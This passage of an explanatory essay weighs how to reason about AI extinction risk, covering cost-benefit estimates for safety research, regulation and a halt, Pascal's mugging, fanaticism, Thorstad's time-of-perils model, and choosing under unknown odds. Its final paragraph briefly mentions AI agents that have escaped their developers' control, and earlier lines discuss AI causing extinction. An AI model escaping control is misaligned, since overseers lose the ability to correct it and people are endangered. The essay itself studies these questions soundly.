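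The mathematician Olle Häggström objects more strongly. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper pointed out that people want things that a count of life-years misses, such as for the world not to end. Someone replied that people do have such preferences. Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

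### Research, regulation and a halt

On almost any of these assumptions, a risk of a few percent is enough to justify attention and research. It would be worth spending $10 billion on AI safety to reduce the risk by 1 in 65,000, which is little more than a hundredth of the sceptics' 0.12% estimate. Research also delays few of AI's benefits, and if it fails, people lose only the money. Supporters of the research need to show that it has a reasonable chance of producing methods that developers will use.

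Costly regulation needs better evidence. Suppose a set of rules costs the United States 0.5% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $1.4 trillion. At $3.9 trillion for each 0.1 percentage points, the rules must lower the risk by about 0.036 points to be worth their cost, even without discounting. That is less than a hundredth of a 5% risk but almost a third of the sceptics' estimate. A law that makes companies write safety reports may not lower the risk at all if they build the same systems anyway. Strict limits on American companies could also move the work to countries with weaker rules. And if the rules delay new medicines, the deaths of people waiting for them also count against the rules.

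A worldwide halt might prevent much more harm, but it is also more likely to fail. Suppose the risk is 10% and a treaty imposing a halt has a 20% chance of holding long enough to remove all of that risk. If the treaty fails, less careful developers take the lead and the risk rises by one percentage point. On average, the treaty lowers the risk by 1.2 points. If failure raised the risk by three points instead, the treaty would make extinction 0.4 points more likely on average, even though the initial risk is still 10%.

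International cooperation can make an expensive measure worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, this is too expensive for the United States alone but would be worth funding for a group of countries that shared the cost. The same reasoning strengthens the case for a treaty, provided that countries keep to it.

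The number of lives lost during a halt also depends on what AI would have achieved. If the only lives lost in a ten-year halt were those in the panel's forecast for the three diseases, the halt would need to lower the risk by only 0.14 points to be worthwhile, and the treaty that lowers it by 1.2 points would easily do so. If superintelligence would have ended all deaths immediately, the halt would need to lower the risk by about 7.5 points, and the same treaty would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

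## Very small probabilities, the long-run future and unknown odds

Multiplying a probability by the size of a loss gives sensible answers when the risk is a few percent and the loss is the lives of people alive now, but strange answers when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. Extinction raises this problem because counting future generations makes the loss enormous, while one person can usually change the risk by only a tiny amount.

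### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated powers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion layers high, and a fourth arrow makes the number vastly larger. Almost nobody would believe the stranger, but someone who decides by expected value can refuse only if they think the probability that the threat is true is about as small as one divided by the number of victims. Common formal methods give a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its description, but this number can be described very briefly, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

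Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him, and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal gives him a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping the promise, so the expected gain in days is

10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99

and Pascal hands over the wallet. In Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, the reward is infinite. As EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out, the mugging works with finite numbers, so doubts about infinity don't remove it.

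One objection is that the stranger might just as easily kill the people after getting the money. But the two chances would have to cancel almost exactly, because if refusing makes the deaths even slightly more likely, the number of victims outweighs the five dollars. Another objection is that bigger promises are less believable. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise could be big enough. Yudkowsky considered such a rule, which would penalise hypotheses that require enormous amounts of computation. He called it a hack, since it would also be a reason to think that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, and said he had no satisfactory solution.

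### Fanaticism and the price of avoiding it

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than any certain good. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call it recklessness and show how reasonable steps lead to it. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers a hundred years with the chance cut by another 0.1%, and so on. Each swap makes the prize ten times as large for a tiny increase in risk, so refusing seems foolish. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

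Anyone who wants to avoid this result must either refuse a swap somewhere or accept that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set the second option aside. They call the first timidity, because it means that at some point no prize, however large, can make up for a slightly lower chance of winning.

One way to justify a refusal is to put a ceiling on how valuable anything can be. But then the value of helping people here could depend on what happened in distant galaxies. If enough good things had happened there, total value would already be near the ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost nothing.

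Another way is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but people can divide outcomes as finely as they like. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of countless slightly different ways those years could go, each with a tiny probability, and someone who ignored them all would see no value in that chance. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst extremes, but their version is still timid.

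They also give an example that makes timidity look bad without using tiny probabilities. A scheme has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose it is changed so that, if it goes ahead, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the rest of the time, which is plainly an improvement. A thousand changes like this produce a scheme with a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and no chance of saving anyone otherwise, but a timid person might have to prefer the original.

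Accepting recklessness is uncomfortable too. A reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to every finite good, as in Pascal's wager. Recklessness is also hard to avoid. If we handle moral uncertainty by weighing ethical theories by their probability, as is common, anyone who gives a reckless theory any credence at all must act recklessly.

### Whether a risk of 1% to 10% is tiny

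The usual reply is that none of this applies to extinction from AI, because a risk of 1% to 10% isn't tiny. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticises how people have started to use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. The reply is right about the risk to humanity. People insure their homes against fires that are much less likely than 1%. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% in the adversarial collaboration is about 1 in 830, more than ten times the 1 in 10,000 risks that people pay to avoid at work.

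The reply is weaker as an answer about what one person should do. Suppose ten million people could together lower the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. On average, each of them would lower it by one in a billion, which is worth about eight lives in a world of 8.2 billion people, so helping may well be a good use of someone's time. But anyone who ignores chances below one in a million would have to refuse to help, and if all ten million refused, the risk would remain at 5%.

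Voting has the same structure. One vote almost never decides a national election, yet few people regard a request to vote as a Pascal's mugging. This is a good reason to judge a joint effort by what it achieves as a whole. But the argument works only if the whole effort lowers the risk, and the next person to join may not contribute as much as the average participant. One more researcher might add nothing, or might speed up the dangerous technology.

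The comparison with Pascal's mugging is fair when someone uses the size of the stakes to make up for a lack of evidence about the effect. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tries to get Pascal to buy him a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect it, so he doesn't need magic powers.

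### Why the long-run future might matter most

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. The second would kill only 1% more of the population, or about 82 million people today, but Parfit thought it would be many times worse. The survivors of the first war could rebuild, even if it took them centuries, whereas after the second there would be no more people, art or science.

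Bostrom and Ord developed this into the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than other good causes, including fighting poverty. In their view, humanity is still young and could flourish for billions of years. If Earth supported a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth ten million lives on average, compared with eight if only people alive today are counted.

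The argument assumes that it is good for future people to exist, as well as good for them to be happy if they do. Someone who rejects this would count only the value of the people alive now, which may already justify a lot of spending.

### Thorstad's challenge

Thorstad accepts the value of future lives for the sake of argument. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he uses a model that comes partly from Ord to argue that a high risk of extinction makes reducing it less valuable than people think. Suppose every century of human existence is worth v, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in each. The expected value of the future is

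v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At r = 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving the next one too, and so on, so the whole future is worth only 4v. At r = 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and leave later risks unchanged. Surviving this century is worth 5v, counting this century and the expected future after it, so the total expected value rises from 0.80 × 5v = 4v to 0.82 × 5v = 4.1v, a gain of 0.1v. At a risk of 2%, survival is worth more, at 50v, but cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is again 0.1v. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains fv, whatever r is, so removing the risk completely gains only v, one century's worth of value.

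If people can reduce the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, their work is worth less when the risk is high. A one-point reduction is worth 0.05v at a 20% risk but 0.5v at 2%, because at the higher risk humanity will probably die out soon anyway.

Assuming that the future improves raises the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If the value of successive centuries rises in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, gains 0.5v. If the proportions are 1, 4, 9 and so on, the same cut gains 4.5v. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century, including this one, gains about 0.56v.

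Extinction still matters despite this. A tenth of v is a tenth of everything good in a century of human life, which is enormous. Thorstad himself said that people should still take such threats seriously, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023). His model removes the much larger value of billions of future years.

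### Whether the danger will pass

Most people who worry about existential risk don't expect it to stay at 20% a century. They think humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, after which the risk will fall to a low level. The table shows Thorstad's figures for the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk is 20% a century during the time of perils.

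| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The gain is large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. If the dangerous period is long, the gain is small because humanity would probably not survive to the end of it, whatever people do now.

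If the danger ends with this century, Thorstad's formula for the gain simplifies to

f × r × v / (later risk per century)

If the later risk is 0.01%, cutting a current risk of 5% by a tenth gains 50v, and cutting a current risk of 10% by a tenth gains 100v. Reducing risk is therefore more valuable when the current risk is higher, the opposite of Thorstad's result for a risk that stays high. People who expect superintelligence either to kill everyone this century or to make humanity safe have this kind of future in mind.

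They need a reason to expect such a low risk later. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) notes that Ord puts the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at about 0.01% a century. Nearly all the danger from technology would therefore have to disappear and stay gone for thousands of centuries, even though people will keep inventing more powerful technologies.

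Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for instance more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that unity would have only a limited effect. If everyone united, the government of a country with 5% of the world's population would have only twenty times as many people to protect. For China and India, each with about a sixth of the world's people, the number would grow only about sixfold.

A model by Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic reason. As in Jones's work on growth, people value survival more as they become richer, so they should spend more on safety. But in his model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most of the people Thorstad is answering think it comes from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And countries may spend too little on safety because much of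 the benefit goes to others.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but those account for very little of Ord's total risk of 1 in 6.

Advanced AI could also end the dangerous period, for example if one very capable system or government managed every other risk. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside, which is a large gap when AI is the main danger. Anyone defending this possibility would still have to show that such a system would remain reliable for an extremely long time. The expert panel that compared slow and rapid AI progress gave no sign of expecting AI to remove other dangers even by 2100.

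Uncertainty about the risk in later centuries strengthens the long-run argument. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. If someone is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century, but gives a 10% chance to two centuries at 20% followed by a risk of 0.01% a century, the expected gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth is about 16v, where v is the value of one century. Nearly all of that gain comes from the optimistic case.

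If the optimistic case has a 10% chance, the long-run argument doesn't require fanaticism, because 10% isn't tiny. It would require fanaticism if that chance were one in a trillion and the future were long enough to make up for it. Whether the argument is a form of Pascal's mugging therefore depends on how plausible a safe future is, as well as on the risk this century.

### Choosing when nobody knows the odds

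All these calculations need probabilities, and critics think nobody can estimate the probability of extinction well enough to use it. The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where people can measure the odds, and uncertainty, where they can't. Someone facing uncertainty could replace a single figure with a range, such as 0.01% to 20% for extinction from AI this century.

A simple way to use the range is to choose a figure in the middle, which can be calculated in more than one way. The arithmetic mean of 0.01% and 20% is about 10%. The geometric mean, which is as many times larger than 0.01% as it is smaller than 20%, is about 0.45%.

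Another approach is to take an action only if it is worthwhile at every probability in the range. If it is worthwhile at only some of them, the range doesn't settle whether to take it, and a reasonable person could choose either way.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Taken literally, it is useless here unless an action rules out extinction completely. If extinction remains possible whether or not people act, the worst cases differ only in the money spent, so the rule favors doing nothing. A more useful version assumes the highest probability of extinction in the range, 20%.

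The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made most sense when people can't estimate the odds, care little about what they could gain above a guaranteed minimum, and face outcomes they can hardly accept. AI may meet the first and third conditions, but it doesn't meet the second if it could cure diseases and make poor countries rich.

In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) defends a more limited form of precaution. He calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it would probably make people worse off, but finds it attractive in some cases where the worst outcome is very bad. When nobody can assign odds, he would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. He thinks strong protective measures against a catastrophe can be reasonable if waiting for more information would be imprudent. But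 a society that spent heavily on every possible catastrophe with unknown odds might have nothing left for serious dangers it knows are likely.

Three hypothetical measures show how far these approaches differ. Research costs the United States $10 billion and removes a twentieth of the risk. Regulation costs $1.4 trillion and removes a tenth. A long halt costs $40 trillion, mostly in lost benefits from AI, and removes half. At $3.9 trillion for each 0.1 percentage points of risk removed, as in the earlier calculation for Americans now alive, research is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.005%, regulation if it is above 0.36%, and the halt if it is above about 2%.

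| Approach | Research | Regulation | Long halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use 0.45% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Require a benefit across the whole range | Yes | No answer | No answer |
| Assume the worst probability, 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compare only the worst outcomes | No | No | No |
| Sunstein's precaution | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |

The last row is a judgement, because Sunstein's approach doesn't produce a number. It is doubtful that his approach supports the halt, because people would give up so much.

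Research does well on nearly every approach, but this result depends on the range of probabilities considered. Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.01% to 0.001% would mean that research was no longer worthwhile at every probability in it. Assuming the worst probability has the opposite weakness, since raising the top of the range can justify a more expensive measure. Replacing one uncertain number with a range therefore still leaves people arguing about where the range should begin and end.

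### Precaution against losing the benefits

Precaution can also count against giving up a technology. Sunstein argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* that risks lie on all sides, so people who tried to take precautions against everything could neither act nor refrain from acting. Halting AI might prevent extinction, but it might also stop people from developing a defence against a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. If nobody knows the odds of either, a rule against running any unknown risk of extinction forbids both building AI and halting it.

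The same problem affects the long-run argument. If humanity needs advanced AI to get out of the dangerous period, a permanent ban could deprive it of nearly all of its future. A temporary halt is easier to defend because people can end it if it proves mistaken, while extinction is permanent. But deaths from curable diseases during the halt would also be permanent, and another disaster might strike before it ends.

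Someone who favours a halt has to explain why extinction caused by AI is more plausible than extinction that AI could have prevented. They might point to AI agents that have already escaped their developers' control, while their opponents might point to past pandemics. Both sides are then comparing probabilities again, if only roughly.
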